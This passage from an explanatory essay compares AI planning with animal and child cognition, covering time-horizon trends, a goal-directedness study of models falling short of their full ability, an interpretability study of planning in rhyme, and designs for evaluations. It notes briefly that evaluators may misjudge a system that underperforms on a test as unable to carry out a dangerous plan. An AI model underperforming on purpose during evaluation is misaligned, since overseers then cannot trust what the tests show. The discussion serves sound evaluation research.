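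On this evidence, AI planning has improved incrementally in the sense that matters most for advance warning, because weak and middling planners came before strong ones. But progress has sometimes been very fast. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to well over 50% in six months, which left little time to study the systems in between.

### What a smooth curve leaves open

Smooth growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete does not show that the underlying processing stayed the same. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 well. The earliest models in that data could do little more than continue a piece of text. By the end of the period, developers had trained models to reason at length before answering and given them tools to act with. Some of these changes might well count as new kinds of processing, yet the trend shows no obvious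 break.

A horizon also averages over many tasks. METR reports that, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if models go abruptly from failing to succeeding at most tasks, the horizon will grow smoothly if these changes happen at different times, as the pass rate of a group of children does. As with the eight-step task, a small gain in reliability can also make a large difference without any new mechanism.

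The scale itself is another difficulty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. Without one, the shape of a curve depends partly on what the researcher chose to plot. Nguyen and Fithian show how this affects time horizons. In a simple version of their model, an AI's chance *p* of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is given by

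log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β f*(log₂ *t*).

Here *α* is the AI's ability, *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get harder, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for the AI. METR's method assumes that *f* is a straight line, so that each doubling of time adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated *f* from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models instead of assuming a shape, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere.

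Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of task length usually adds 1 unit of difficulty, but that going from 2 to 30 minutes adds only half a unit. A company then releases two models in turn, each able to handle half a unit more difficulty than the one before. The first raises the horizon from 2 minutes to 30, and the second raises it from 30 minutes to about 42. The first release looks like a much bigger advance, although the two improvements in ability were equal. So a jump in the horizon is no better evidence for a new mechanism than a smooth rise is against one.

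### Looking for goals and plans directly

Some researchers try to measure goal pursuit separately from ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities toward a given goal. They tested models in a simulated world of blocks, where a task might involve gathering information about the blocks, thinking about which to use and building something. They measured how well a model did on each part of a task, then used this to estimate how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used its abilities.

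Suppose a model has the skills to build a tower 10 units high, random choices would produce one of 2 units, and the model builds one of 8. It has achieved 6 of the 8 units it could gain over random choices, or 75%. Everitt and colleagues found that most models fell short of full goal-directedness, that each model's shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and that encouragement in the instructions made only a moderate difference.

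This resembles the distinction between a child who cannot foresee the locked box and one who can but doesn't bother to take the key. It also matters for the dispute about warning. If a model uses only part of its ability, training it to be more persistent could quickly improve its results without teaching it any new skill. Evaluators could predict this if they measured performance on the parts of a task as well as on the whole. The models in that study are now more than a year old, and developers have since trained agents to keep going on long tasks, so the shortfall may have shrunk.

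Other researchers study a model's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was about somebody who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Patterns of activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model began the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

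This is planning in the loose sense, and the evidence for it is better than in most animal studies, because researchers can't replace a raven's memory of one box with a memory of another and see whether the bird picks up a different tool. The intervention shows that something in the model represented a later word and affected the earlier ones. Lind's associative model has no such representation.

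The plan covered only a single line of verse, and the model had learned from a great deal of rhyming text. The experiment does not show how an agent keeps working on a project for hours, which may depend on written notes as much as on activity inside the model. But a small model could already plan a few words ahead when AI agents could complete only short tasks. If this planning required a new mechanism, the mechanism appeared well before agents could complete the long tasks they handled in 2026.

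### What evaluators can borrow

The controls from animal research apply well to AI, and some are easier to use. Experimenters can't tell a raven that its box will be gone tomorrow, but they can tell a language model about such changes. They could let an agent use two programs successfully, tell it that a service one of them needs will close tonight, and let it save one program for tomorrow. An agent that looks ahead should save the program that will still work, while one that relied only on past success or current conditions would have no reason to prefer either.

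The experimenters could repeat the test with fresh copies of the agent, changing the names, order and wording each time. They would still have to worry that the agent had read many stories about people preparing for a closure. Animals have read no such stories, but they are hard to instruct.

The rule about failed tests also applies to AI, where a wrong conclusion can do more harm. A psychologist's mistaken conclusion that dogs cannot track hidden objects can be corrected later, but an evaluator who wrongly concludes that an AI system cannot carry out a dangerous plan may help to release it. Before relying on a failed test, evaluators should at least try other software, other wording and more attempts.

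Neither the ages at which children develop abilities nor the order in which they develop them applies well to AI. Children keep track of hidden toys long before they can say what to pack for a journey, and nobody would expect a child who could not track a hidden toy to manage a week's work. AI systems do not follow that order. One may lose track of a chair as soon as the picture is gone, while another built in much the same way finishes a programming task that takes an expert all day.
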